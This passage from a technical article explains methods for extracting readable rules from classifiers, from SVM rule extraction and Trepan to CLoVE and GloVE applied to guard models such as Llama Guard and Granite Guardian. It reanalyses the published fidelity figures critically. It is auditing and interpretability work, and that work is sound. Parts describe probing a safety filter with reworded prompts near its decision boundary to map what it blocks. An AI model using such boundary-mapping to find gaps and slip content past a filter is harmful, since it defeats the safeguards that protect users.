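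In the heart disease data, the rules were 8.5 points more accurate than the SVM. They disagreed with it on about nine of the 77 patients (12%) and must have been right about nearly all of them. The rules therefore corrected some of the SVM's mistakes instead of reproducing them.

All four SVMs were linear, because Barakat and Diederich got their best results that way. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about curved boundaries like those in AlignTree, the SVM-based filter described earlier.

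Rules fitted to support vectors can also leave out a feature the filter uses. The two-feature filter's support vectors are (1, 0), which it blocks, and (1, 1), which it allows. They differ only in x₂, so a tree fitted to them can only learn something like "if x₂ is below 0.5, block". This rule leaves out weapon content and would block a soup recipe, where x₁ and x₂ are both 0. The filter allows the recipe because the kernel sum there is 0.23. On evenly spread prompts, the rule's fidelity is 61%, compared with 89% for an empty rule set.

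The problem also arises with more than two support vectors. Training keeps examples that are close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the support vectors include few of the ordinary prompts that make up most traffic. If all the borderline prompts mention weapons, checking for weapons can't separate them, so a tree trained only on those prompts won't include that condition.

### Growing a box until it reaches the boundary

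Because the formula for the score is known, a method can also compute where the decision changes. In *Linguistic Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, Fu, Wang and colleagues start from a support vector of the class they want to describe and change one feature at a time, in both directions, until the score reaches zero. They find these crossing points by evaluating the score at 21 evenly spaced values, looking for a change of sign, and refining the result with Newton's method, a standard procedure for solving equations. The crossing points set the sides of a box. If changing a feature never brings the score to zero, the rule has no condition on that feature, so this method's rules can be shorter than those from SVM+Prototypes.

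Starting from the support vector (1, 0) in the two-feature filter, the method varies one feature at a time and finds that the decision changes when x₁ falls to 0.32 or when x₂ rises to 0.23. The resulting box contains every prompt that the filter blocks, but the filter allows more than a quarter of the box. The method misses this because it never tests the far corner, where both features have changed.

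A second phase is meant to correct this. If a training example of the other class lies inside the box, the method moves one side inwards to exclude it, choosing the side that leaves the largest box. It repeats this until no such examples remain. A last phase deletes any rule if another rule covers all of its training examples.

The correction works only where there are training examples. In the two-feature filter, the only allowed example we know of is (1, 1), which is already outside the box, so the correction would not remove the bad corner. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2008), makes the same criticism and warns that this limitation may lead to low fidelity. An auditor can reduce the problem by drawing random points inside each box and classifying them with the SVM.

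Fu and colleagues nevertheless report the highest fidelity of the methods covered here. They used three public data sets: 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, 178 wines with 13, and 683 breast tumours with 9.

| | Fidelity, curved boundary | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity, straight boundary | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 100% | 7 | 3.3 | 97.8% | 6 | 7.7 |
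| Wines | 99.3% | 6 | 4.3 | 97.2% | 4 | 7 |
| Breast tumours | 99.3% | 7 | 5.3 | 95.6% | 4 | 8 |

Fu and colleagues don't describe a separate test set for these figures, and the boxes had been adjusted to fit the training examples, so fidelity on new inputs may be lower. The SVMs were also at least 97% accurate. When a classifier is nearly always right, rules that are nearly always right will usually agree with it, even if they use different criteria.

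The rules that Fu and colleagues extracted for breast tumours never used three of the nine features. They trained a new SVM on the other six and got the same classification result, which supports the conclusion that the three features hardly mattered. An auditor who can retrain a filter could run the same check when the extracted rules unexpectedly omit a feature.

Rules matched the curved boundaries better than the straight ones, probably because a slanted straight line needs a staircase of boxes, while a curved boundary often encloses a compact group of examples that fits into one. With a straight boundary, though, a method can guarantee that a box contains no mistakes, because the worst point of a box under a linear score is always a corner, and the signs of the weights show which corner it is. The overview by Martens and colleagues describes a method by Fung and colleagues (2005) that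 uses this property. It finds the largest box, or the one covering the most examples, that touches the boundary at one corner and lies entirely on one side. It then repeats the search in the remaining regions, which gives rules that do not overlap. The method works only for linear classifiers, but many probes are linear.

### Extra examples near the support vectors

The tree in the eclectic method performed badly on the two-feature filter because it had only two examples to learn from. An auditor who can run the SVM can generate as many as needed. Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) proposed ALBA (Active Learning-Based Approach), which creates new examples where they are likely to be most informative. Active learning means choosing which examples to learn from.

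ALBA first replaces the labels of all the training examples with the SVM's decisions, which removes contradictions. If two almost identical prompts have opposite human labels, the SVM will usually give both the same label, so the rule learner no longer has to account for the difference. ALBA then picks support vectors at random, shifts each of their features by a small random amount, and labels the resulting points with the SVM. It trains an ordinary rule learner on the relabelled examples and the new points together. ALBA starts from support vectors because they tend to be close to the boundary, where labelled points are most useful to a rule learner.

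Suppose the shifts in the two-feature filter are at most 0.3. Around (1, 0), the SVM blocks the new points with x₂ below about 0.2 and allows most of the others, so the tree's limit on x₂ moves from 0.5 to about 0.2. This change raises fidelity from 61% to about 90%. But all the new points have an x₁ of at least 0.7, so none shows that the filter allows prompts with little weapon content. The tree can learn that only from ordinary training examples, which is a good reason for ALBA to keep them.

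Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel report that the extra examples made the rules both more accurate and more comprehensible on several public data sets. Extra examples don't always make rules more comprehensible, because more examples near a curved boundary also give a tree more detail to fit, and a tree without a size limit may grow. Accuracy is again not the measure an auditor needs. An earlier comparison, *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007), has the same limitation. It found that extracted rules lost only a small percentage of the SVM's performance on medical, credit and other standard data.

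### What breaks on text

The data sets with published figures in this section have at most 22 features. Ramon and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly validated rule extraction on data with up to about 50 features. The news posts in their study have 41,356, one per word, and 99.87% of the values are zero, so an average post contains about 54 different words. Martens and colleagues remark in their overview that SVMs are particularly good at handling data with many features, but they knew of no method for extracting rules from SVMs that could cope with such data.

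SVM+Prototypes makes the boxes too small. The width of a box along a feature depends on the difference between the prototype and the chosen support vector. If a word occurs in none of the posts in a cluster, both values are zero and so is the width, so the rule excludes every post containing that word. A cluster of 100 posts with 54 words each contains at most 5,400 different words. The rule would therefore exclude posts containing any of about 36,000 other words, and a single name that doesn't appear in the cluster would put a new post outside the box.

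Text embeddings have fewer features and hardly any zeros, but boxes shrink there too. Suppose each condition in a rule includes 90% of all prompts, and the features are independent. A rule with 10 conditions then covers 35% of prompts, and a rule with 50 covers 0.5%. With 384 conditions, one for each number in the embedding that Reflex-Guard uses, coverage is about 3 in a billion billion. Real features are correlated, so coverage would fall more slowly, but a rule with hundreds of conditions would still cover very few prompts. Testing every corner is also impossible, because a box in 384 dimensions has 2³⁸⁴ of them, a number with 116 digits.

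Even the best possible box covers little. Take a linear classifier with n features and positive weights wᵢ, and consider the region where all features are at least zero and w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ c. According to the derivation that Ren gives for the method of Fung and colleagues, the largest box in that region extends to xᵢ = c/(n·wᵢ) along each feature, provided none of these limits exceeds the feature's maximum. Comparing volumes, and assuming that the maximum values do not cut off any of the region, the box fills this share of it:

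n! / nⁿ

The first box fills 50% of the space for two features, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten. Later boxes fill some of what remains, but each one leaves up to n new regions to search, where n is the number of features.

The method of Fu and colleagues would probably fail in the opposite way. Suppose an SVM has 384 features between 0 and 1, and γ is 1/384 (one divided by the number of features, a common choice). Changing a single feature changes each similarity in the score by at most 0.3%. Unless the support vector is almost on the boundary, changing that feature alone will never bring the score to zero, so the rule will get no condition on it. When this happens for every feature, the box is the entire space and the rule is "block everything". The second phase would then have to shape the box by excluding allowed training examples one at a time, so the final conditions would depend more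 on which examples were in the training set than on the SVM's boundary.

The number of support vectors adds to the difficulty. In the four medical data sets, between 9% and 39% of the training examples were support vectors. At those rates, a filter trained on 50,000 prompts would have 4,500 to 19,500 support vectors, and a method that grows a box from each would start with that many rules. Current hardware could compute them, but no one could read them all. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce too many rules when there are many features, but suggest that experts could still learn something from the few interesting ones.

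The eclectic method is the easiest of these to adapt to text, because the tree doesn't have to use the same features as the SVM. An auditor who has the original prompts behind the support vectors can describe each one in words or named concepts, have the SVM classify it from its embedding, and fit the tree to the readable descriptions. The auditor should also add ordinary prompts, to avoid the mistake with the soup recipe. ALBA's extra points don't help here, because a randomly shifted embedding generally does not correspond to any text, so there is no prompt to check for a request for instructions or a description of a violent act. New examples near the boundary would have to be real prompts, such as reworded versions of the originals, which the auditor then runs through the filter.

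## Extracting rules from a filter's answers alone

Pedagogical rule extraction, which uses only the filter's decisions, has four steps:

1. Collect prompts.
2. Send each prompt to the filter and record whether the filter blocks or allows it.
3. Describe each prompt in the rule vocabulary, and train a rule learner, such as a decision tree, to predict the recorded decisions.
4. Prune the result by removing conditions that don't improve its predictions on other prompts.

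Barakat and Diederich, in *Learning-based rule-extraction from support vector machines*, tried a simple version of this. They trained an SVM on one part of the data, fitted a decision tree to its decisions on another part, and measured the tree's fidelity to the SVM on the rest. On four medical data sets, two or three short rules reached 79% to 100% fidelity. In another study, with data about the same four diseases, their eclectic method, which fits the tree to support vectors, did better on two and worse on the other two. Using support vectors therefore showed no clear advantage, although the two studies used different SVMs.

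### How a tree learns from decisions

Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 prompts, and the rule vocabulary contains only two concepts.

| Prompts | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a weapon and ask for instructions | 70 | 65 |
| Mention a weapon only | 50 | 15 |
| Ask for instructions only | 230 | 5 |
| Neither | 650 | 15 |

The learner compares the two conditions by how well each separates blocked prompts from allowed ones. A common measure is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group that the filter blocks. It is 0 when the filter blocks all or none of the group and 0.5 when it blocks half. The 1,000 prompts have an impurity of 0.18. Splitting them by weapons lowers the average impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by size, to 0.09. Splitting them by requests for instructions lowers it only to 0.16.

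The tree therefore splits by weapons first. It then splits the 120 weapon prompts by whether they ask for instructions, and the path to the group with 65 blocks becomes the rule "if the prompt mentions a weapon and asks for instructions, block". With "allow" as the default decision, the rule differs from the filter on 40 prompts. It blocks 5 that the filter allows and misses 35 that the filter blocks. Fidelity is 96%, compared with 90% for an empty rule set.

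With more features to choose from, a tree keeps finding splits, some of which fit the filter's decisions only by chance. For example, it might split on the word "Tuesday" because the filter happened to block all three weapon prompts that mention it. Pruning tests such a split on further prompts and deletes it if it doesn't help predict the filter's decisions there. The test must use those decisions rather than correct labels.

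A hosted filter may also change while the auditor is sending queries, as Fable 5's did in its launch week. Resending some of the first prompts at the end can help detect such a change.

### Trepan: new queries for every split

An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples to work with after each split. In the example above, the second split was based on only 120 prompts, and a third would be based on 50 or 70. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this by querying the classifier again at every split. They designed their algorithm, Trepan, for neural networks, but it uses only the network's decisions and so works with any classifier.

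Trepan starts by having the network label its own training examples. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose the end point (leaf) of the tree where a split could raise fidelity the most.
2. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that leaf, generate more that meet all the conditions on the path to it, and have the network classify them.
3. Find the best split for these examples.
4. For each new leaf, query the network until it is clear whether nearly all inputs there get the same decision. If they do, leave it alone.

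The tree stops growing when no leaf needs splitting or when it has 15 splits. To choose a leaf n in the first step, Trepan computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that end up at the leaf. A leaf that 40% of prompts reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.02. A leaf that only 5% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.025, so Trepan splits that one first.

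A split may also be an "m-of-n" condition, such as "at least two of these three: mentions a weapon, asks for instructions, names a victim". Trepan starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, as long as they improve the split. It would take three ordinary rules to express this example, one for each pair of conditions.

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four data sets with 13 to 64 features. Fidelity on test examples was 96% for votes in the US Congress, 94% for heart disease, and 92% and 86% for two tasks with DNA sequences. The trees had 9 to 12 splits on average. On the larger DNA task, an ordinary tree trained on the correct labels had 155 splits and was slightly less accurate than Trepan's tree. Trepan's tree had 10 splits, though these contained 36 conditions in total.

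Trepan's way of generating inputs works poorly for text because it draws each feature separately, according to how often each value occurs in the training data. If "Hong" and "Kong" each occur in 1% of prompts, always together, 99% of the generated inputs that contain "Hong" will lack "Kong". The filter's decisions on such inputs are poor evidence of how it treats real prompts.

### Querying where the classifier is unsure

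Trepan spreads its queries over everything that reaches a leaf. In *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015), Junqué de Fortuny and Martens, of the University of Antwerp, concentrate them near the boundary between the two decisions. ALBA, the method of Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel, does the same but needs support vectors to find the boundary. The Antwerp method looks for training examples with unconvincing scores instead, so it works with any classifier that returns a score. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, describe how it creates new points:

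1. Take the training examples with the most uncertain scores.
2. Pair each one with the nearest example that gets the opposite decision.
3. Sort the pairs by distance, closest first.
4. Create a new point on the straight line between the two examples in each pair, and repeat until there are enough.

The classifier labels the new points, and the auditor trains any rule learner on the enlarged data. Suppose a filter allows a prompt with a weapon score of 0.40 and blocks one with 0.60. A decision tree trained on these two points would put the limit halfway, at 0.50. If the filter also allows new points at 0.45, 0.52 and 0.56, the limit must lie between 0.56 and 0.60.

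For a text filter, the new points must again be reworded prompts. If a filter allows "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" and blocks "Which cleaning products make a poison gas?", the auditor could try "Which cleaning products make a dangerous gas?" This also works when the filter returns no scores, because the auditor needs only the filter's decisions to find the nearest prompt with the opposite decision.

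Junqué de Fortuny and Martens extracted trees and rules from neural networks, SVMs and random forests on 25 data sets. These had significantly higher accuracy and fidelity than the output of ordinary rule learners. But according to Arzamasov and colleagues, Junqué de Fortuny and Martens only kept their rule sets about as large as those of the ordinary learners, which had no size limit. The result therefore doesn't show that the extra points improve a rule set short enough to read.

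### Whether generated inputs help

Arzamasov and colleagues tested this on 30 data sets with numerical features. They trained two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and boosted trees, on 100 or 400 examples, used 14 methods to supply extra inputs, labelled these with the trained model, and fitted trees and rules to the result. Only three of the 21 earlier extraction methods they list were published with a comparison against another such method.

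Arzamasov and colleagues found that almost every method of supplying extra inputs made trees more accurate when the trees could grow freely. When they limited or tuned the trees' size, six of the methods, including the closest equivalents of Trepan's generator and the Antwerp one, tended to do worse than no extra inputs in the runs with 400 examples. A small tree probably can't make use of many points along the boundary because it has too few splits to follow it closely.

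Four methods did improve small trees, in both fidelity and accuracy, and all four keep the new inputs close to real ones. One takes a real example and shifts all its features slightly, so that combinations of features stay realistic. In 750 runs using this method with a random forest and 400 examples, trees of tuned size became more accurate in 479 and less accurate in 207. The study's goal was to improve accuracy on small data sets, and the original examples kept their correct labels during training. An auditor would replace those labels with the filter's decisions.

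Unlabeled real inputs tended to work even better, even though there were fewer of them. This helps auditors of text filters, who can usually find plenty of real prompts.

Lu and Ester (2019), in *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation*, also had little success with inputs drawn evenly at random, probably because these didn't resemble real ones. Sampling from an estimate of how real inputs are distributed helped only slightly. They got better results by taking a real input that doesn't meet a rule's conditions and changing only the features the rule mentions. An auditor can do this with prompts, for example by changing "Who invented the crossbow?" to "How do I build a crossbow?" to test the rule about weapons and instructions.

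Lu and Ester's algorithm builds a rule set through small changes, such as adding a condition, and queries the classifier on generated inputs when it is unclear which of two changes is better. On census data, the rules agreed with a neural network on 88.4% of cases without generated inputs and 89.7% with them. Adding the same number of generated inputs before the search began gave 89.5%, so most of the gain came from the extra inputs rather than the timing of the queries.

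Prompts that an auditor picks or edits for their usefulness are no longer a representative sample of the traffic. IEEE's *Active learning* notes that this complicates unbiased evaluation, so the auditor needs separate prompts to measure fidelity.

### When blocks are rare

A rule learner that maximises fidelity may leave rare blocks undescribed, because missing them barely lowers fidelity. *Enabling Regional Explainability by Automatic and Model-agnostic Rule Extraction* (2024) criticises existing methods for sacrificing the rare class to overall performance, and proposes extracting rules for a chosen subgroup of inputs instead. For a filter, the subgroup could be inputs on a topic where blocks are common.

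Lu and Ester's experiment shows that overall agreement can be misleading. One of the methods they compared grows a tree and, like Trepan, generates new inputs at each split. Its rules agreed with the neural network on 83% of test cases but found only 22% of the network's positive decisions. Their published figures imply that about 21% of the decisions were positive, so an empty rule set, which labels every case negative, would have agreed on about 79%. Lu and Ester's own rules agreed on 90% and found 69% of the positives. An auditor should therefore report the share of blocked prompts that the rules cover as well as overall agreement.

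Oversampling blocked prompts gives them more influence on the rules a learner finds, but the auditor then has to reweight the sample to measure rule precision. Suppose a filter blocks 1% of traffic, and the auditor trains a tree on 500 blocked and 500 allowed prompts. A leaf with 50 blocked and 10 allowed prompts looks like a rule with 83% precision. But each allowed prompt in the sample represents 99 times as much traffic as each blocked one. With those weights, the leaf has 990 allowed prompts for every 50 blocked ones, and rule precision is 5%.

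Ten allowed prompts are too few for a reliable estimate, and the weighting magnifies any error in that number. Before discarding the rule, the auditor should find more real prompts that meet its conditions and send them to the filter.

### How many queries

Learning theory offers a minimum number of queries for a given fidelity. Suppose a tree agrees with the filter on all m prompts used to fit it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will disagree on at most a share ε of further prompts from the same source, provided that

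m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of trees the learner could have produced. The more there are, the more likely one is to fit the queries by luck. With 30 yes-or-no concepts and seven splits, there are about 2.4 quadrillion possible trees. The formula uses the logarithm of that number, so about 1,900 prompts are enough for 98% fidelity with 95% confidence.

Few extracted trees fit every query, so *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to trees that make a limited number of mistakes. The paper tests this on four small language models that fill a blank with "he" or "she" in sentences giving a person's birth period, region and occupation. Occupation mattered most in the extracted trees, and the most common rule was that a nurse is "she". Ozaki and colleagues calculated that 80% fidelity with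 90% confidence required 124 to 546 queries, depending on the size of the tree and the number of mistakes. Only 360 different sentences were possible, so in the more demanding cases, querying all of them would have taken fewer queries and given an exact result.

A guarantee of 80% fidelity is useless for most filters, since an empty rule set achieves it whenever the filter blocks fewer than 20% of prompts. The theory also assumes that some tree in the chosen vocabulary reproduces the classifier exactly, which is unrealistic for a guard model. Testing the finished rules on held-out inputs avoids that assumption. The formula is more useful for planning, because it shows roughly how the number of queries must grow with the vocabulary and the size of the tree.

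### Which rule learner

A decision tree produces rules that place every prompt under exactly one rule. Other learners produce rules that may overlap, with a default decision for inputs that no rule covers. Subgroup discovery looks for individual rules that each cover many inputs of one class and few of the other. It suits a filter that rarely blocks, because the auditor can look for rules that describe blocked prompts without describing everything the filter allows.

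Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 methods for approximating random forests with simpler models, using 11 simulations and 67 benchmark data sets. No method was best for every purpose, and only half of the methods could handle classification in the versions tested. On the 39 classification data sets, the inTrees method had the best average rank for agreement with the forest. This method is decompositional. It collects rules from the paths through the forest's own trees and keeps a short list of them.

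Two kinds of decision tree that learn only from the forest's predictions came next. One chooses its splits with statistical tests, and the other, CART, chooses splits that reduce impurity, as in the example above. CART had the best average rank on the 13 largest data sets, so an auditor with plenty of prompts may lose little by seeing only the filter's decisions, though ranks don't show how large the differences were.

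Mairhöfer and colleagues required every leaf of the fitted trees to contain at least 10% of the training examples, which would not suit a filter that rarely blocks. If a filter blocks 2% of prompts, even a leaf containing every blocked prompt would consist mostly of allowed ones, so the tree would never predict a block.

Mairhöfer and colleagues also checked whether the simpler models used the same variables as the forest. In one simulation, the method that best matched the forest's predictions used rather different variables, so it had high external fidelity but low internal fidelity.

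The size of the rule set usually matters more to a reader than the choice of learner. Lu and Ester subtract 0.01 from a rule set's fidelity for each rule, so another rule must raise fidelity by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Their 24 rules agreed with the neural network on 89.7% of cases. A CART tree agreed on 91.0% but had 4,406 rules.

### An emotion classifier whose rules named no emotion

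A filter trained to detect harm may have learned a topic instead, and extracted rules should reveal this. In *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines: An Introduction*, Diederich (2008) faced a similar question about an SVM trained to detect emotion in business news from the Persian Gulf.

An algorithm, rather than human readers, produced the emotion labels. It grouped the articles by their less common words, and the frequent words in each group supplied four categories: "boom", "confident", "regret" and "demand". Diederich and his collaborators then removed the words that identified the categories from the articles. They trained an SVM on 734 articles to recognise one of the four categories, but don't say which. When they tested it on each article after training on all the others, it misclassified 8.6% of the articles and found 70% of those in the target category.

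Diederich extracted rules by running the SVM on a separate set of 120 articles and fitting a decision tree to its decisions. Only 8 of the 120 were positive. The SVM used up to 6,484 word stems, which was too many for the tree learner, so the tree could use only the 200 most frequent.

The resulting rules were short, and none contained a word for an emotion. An article counted as positive if the stem "estat" appeared often enough and the article also contained "suppli" or enough instances of "close". Almost every "estate" in the articles was part of "real estate", a reference to the building boom in Dubai, and "suppli" came from phrases about oil supplies.

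The tree disagreed with the SVM on only 1.7% of the 120 articles, but it had learned from those same articles. Diederich also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a tree on nine tenths of the articles, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every article has been tested. The error rose to 13.3% (16 articles), and the trees missed practically all the positives. Always answering "no" would have been wrong on only 8 articles (6.7%), so the trees must also have raised about eight false alarms.

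Diederich tried other ways of extracting rules from the same data. He trained a series of ten trees, each concentrating on the mistakes of the earlier ones. Together they classified all 120 articles correctly, using words such as "war", "oil", "dubai", "hous" and "declin". A different tree learner used "valu", "invest" and "currenc". He also trained a neural network and measured which inputs affected it most. "Real" and "estat" were among the top five, though the analysis also picked out "profit", which he regarded as having emotional content.

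The SVM may have learned to recognise a topic. In that case the extraction succeeded, because it exposed a classifier that did something other than its supposed task. But the 200 stems may also have left out the words the SVM relied on. Earlier research had found that rare words contribute to text classification, and the tree had no access to them. Diederich therefore drew no firm conclusion. He added that "war", "iraq" and "declin" may have carried emotion at the time, and that the SVM did separate the emotion category from the others reasonably well.

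Diederich doesn't discuss a simpler reason to expect no emotion words in the rules. He had removed the words that defined the categories, so neither the SVM nor the tree could use them. The SVM had to recognise the categories from the articles' other words, which in business news mostly reflect the topic. A category called "boom" is also hard to separate from the topic of construction.

The cross-validation also undermines any interpretation of the rules. The trees were learning the SVM's decisions, so their cross-validation error measures how often they disagreed with it. Their fidelity was about 87%, while an empty rule set, which labels every article negative, would have reached 93%. Diederich's summary table lists the rules' fidelity as "not tested" and their recall as 90%, which doesn't fit with trees that missed nearly every positive article. With only eight positive articles, "estat"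 could easily have appeared in the rules by chance, whatever the SVM had learned.

The obvious remedy would have been more positive articles. Diederich could also have tested whether the 200 stems were enough by deleting all other words from the articles and counting how many of the SVM's decisions changed. He instead proposed training another SVM on word pairs, because "real estate" is easier to understand than "estat". But rules extracted from that SVM would describe it rather than the original, so it would be safer to keep the original SVM and let the tree use word pairs.

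Diederich's rules were excellent by the usual count of rules and conditions, but they didn't help a reader understand how the SVM recognised emotion. He therefore proposed another criterion, semantic comprehensibility, meaning whether the rules make sense to the person who needs the explanation. He didn't define it formally or provide a way to measure it, and he judged that his own rules failed it. The criterion is useful for rejecting rules that nobody can interpret, but a rule that makes sense may still be wrong about the classifier. If the tree had picked "delighted" instead of "estat", readers would probably have accepted the rule, even though the eight positive articles would have been equally weak evidence for it.

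## Extracting rules from language models used as filters

Guard models respond to a prompt's meaning as well as its words, so rules made only of words or word stems tend to describe these models badly. Two recent methods are meant to produce better conditions for the rules. One uses a second language model to name the concepts in each prompt, and doesn't require access to the filter's internals. The other extracts words from the filter's activations.

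### Explaining one decision with CLoVE

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) proposes two algorithms. CLoVE explains single decisions, and GloVE merges those explanations into rules that describe the whole filter. The researchers tested two guard models, Meta's Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, which is developed by their employer, IBM.

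Their example is the prompt "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a guard model wrongly labelled harmful. CLoVE explains the decision in four steps:

1. A second language model argues that the prompt is harmful, then that it is harmless, and condenses each argument into short concepts. Gajcin and colleagues use a separate model because many guard models can output only a label.
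2. A method called LIME finds the words that pushed the filter towards each verdict. "Cut off" pushed it towards harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" towards harmless.
3. A language model acting as verifier compares each concept with those words and discards any concept they don't support.
4. CLoVE puts the remaining concepts into one statement: harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

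The "despite" half is useful to an auditor because it suggests what the filter gave too little weight. Here, that would be the cooking.

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes many altered copies of one input, for example by deleting words, and records what the classifier predicts for each. It then fits a simple model to these predictions, typically a weighted sum:

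score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is in the copy and 0 if it has been removed, and the weight wᵢ measures the word's influence. Suppose the fish prompt scores 0.7 for harm. Without "cut off" it scores 0.2, without "cooking" 0.9, and without either 0.3. Copies with "cut off" average 0.80 and copies without it average 0.25, so the weight of "cut off" is the difference, 0.55. The same calculation gives "cooking" a weight of −0.15.

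### Merging the explanations with GloVE

GloVE turns the local statements into a graph. Each concept is a node, with arguments for "harmful" on one side and arguments for "harmless" on the other, and a link joins opposing concepts that appear in the same statement. GloVE then repeats these steps for a number of rounds:

1. Pick a group of similar concepts on one side, using the similarity of their embeddings.
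2. Have a language model suggest several labels for the group.
3. Keep the label that the most concepts imply, according to FactReasoner, a program that estimates how probably one statement follows from another.
4. Merge the concepts that imply the label with a probability above a threshold t. The new node inherits all their links.

Each remaining concept u becomes a rule of the form "harmful if u, despite v₁, v₂, …" or "harmless if u, despite v₁, v₂, …". A rule covers a prompt if u and at least one of the v concepts are present. A concept with no links becomes the simpler rule "harmful if u".

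Merging can create rules about cases that nobody observed. Suppose one statement is "cutting off heads, despite culinary context" and another is "stabbing, despite video game". If the two violent concepts merge into "physical violence", the new rule also covers stabbing in a kitchen, even if nobody gave the filter such a prompt.

The word "despite" also works oddly as a condition. Once "physical violence" is linked to harmless concepts, its rule covers only prompts that contain at least one of them. The rule would not cover a plain request for help with a stabbing that doesn't mention a kitchen or a game.

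Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves every original link, and they give a lower bound on how well the original concepts support the final ones. The bound is multiplied by t each round, so with t at 0.9 it falls to 35% of its starting value after ten rounds. Both results concern how the rules relate to the local statements, so they don't guarantee that the rules match the filter's decisions. That match can only be measured by testing.

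### The word-based comparison

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, a method from *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024). GELPE also starts from LIME or a similar method, but its rules use words rather than concepts. It reduces words to their dictionary forms, averages each one's influence over many inputs, and keeps the most influential words for each class, along with pairs of them that occur close together. It then fits a decision tree to the classifier's decisions. The resulting rules form an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier one did.

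Agiollo and colleagues extracted rules from 70% of each data set and tested them on the other 30%. For a language model that detects spam in YouTube comments, they extracted 32 rules with 88% fidelity using the words LIME selected. Using more words raised fidelity to 94% but produced 57 rules with about nine conditions each.

The choice of LIME matters. SHAP, another method that scores words by removing them, gave 43% fidelity in the setting where LIME gave 88%. Agiollo and colleagues averaged each method's word scores over many inputs to the same classifier and found no correlation between the two sets of averages. CLoVE can use any method of this kind, so replacing LIME with SHAP might change which concepts pass the verifier and therefore change the rules.

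### Fidelity against a constant answer

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on seven data sets. Its fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% for Granite Guardian and from 57% to 97% for Llama Guard. To interpret these figures, an auditor needs to know how a rule that always blocks or always allows would score.

*SafeRoute* (2025), a paper about choosing between guard models, reports that 522 of the 1,680 prompts in OpenAIMod (31%) are harmful. The rule "allow everything" would therefore match 69% of the labels. Its fidelity to the filter, however, depends on the share of prompts the filter blocks, which may be far above or below 31%.

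The published figures make it possible to estimate this. Besides fidelity, Gajcin and colleagues report F1, which combines the precision of the rules' blocks with the share of the filter's blocks that the rules find. If A is fidelity and F is F1, the share of prompts that both the rules and the filter block is

F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F))

For Granite Guardian on SafeRLHF, A is 0.84 and F is 0.87, which means the extracted rules and the filter both block about 54% of prompts. They disagree on another 16%, so the filter blocks between 54% and 70% of prompts. A rule that blocks everything would therefore have an A between 0.54 and 0.70.

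The table gives the better of the two constant answers for each case. The ranges for Granite Guardian come from GloVE's figures. The minimums for Llama Guard come from GELPE's figures, which narrow the answer down more. A dash means the rounded figures are too imprecise or contradict each other.

| Data set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | GELPE | Constant answer | Llama Guard: GloVE | GELPE | Constant answer |
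|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 80–92% | 93% | 97% | – |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 50–68% | 73% | 73% | at least 70% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | – | 97% | 99% | – |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 50–65% | 57% | 68% | at least 62% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 54–70% | 70% | 61% | at least 58% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | – | 97% | 99% | – |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 55–81% | 60% | 63% | at least 61% |

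The best evidence for GloVE is its fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod and SafeRLHF, which is well above that of always giving the same answer. Its fidelity to Llama Guard was at most a few points better than that baseline on BeaverTails and probably worse on OpenAIMod and XSTest.

GELPE's highest scores, 99% agreement with Llama Guard on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative. Both data sets are collections of harmful requests, so a competent filter blocks nearly all of them, and the rule "block everything" would score almost as well as a perfect description of the filter.

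GELPE's very low scores for Granite Guardian are hard to explain. It matched the filter on only 22% of SimpleSafetyTests, so reversing all its decisions would have matched 78%. A decision tree fitted to the filter's decisions on that data set should match them at least about as often as always giving the same answer would. Something probably went wrong with the baseline there, so GloVE's large lead is weak evidence that concepts work better than words.

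Some of the figures can't come from the same prompts. For Llama Guard on OpenAIMod, GloVE's figures imply that the filter blocked at least 42% of prompts, while GELPE's imply that it allowed at least 61%. These add up to more than 100%, so the constant answers calculated for Llama Guard and the comparison between the methods are approximate.

The main text also doesn't describe a split between the prompts that supplied the concepts and those used for scoring. If the same prompts were used for both, fidelity could be lower on new prompts.

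### What the check on labels contributes

Gajcin and colleagues ran GloVE again without FactReasoner, the program that checks the labels of merged concepts. The full method's scores changed between the two sets of results, in one case from 83% to 74%, so small differences in score mean little.

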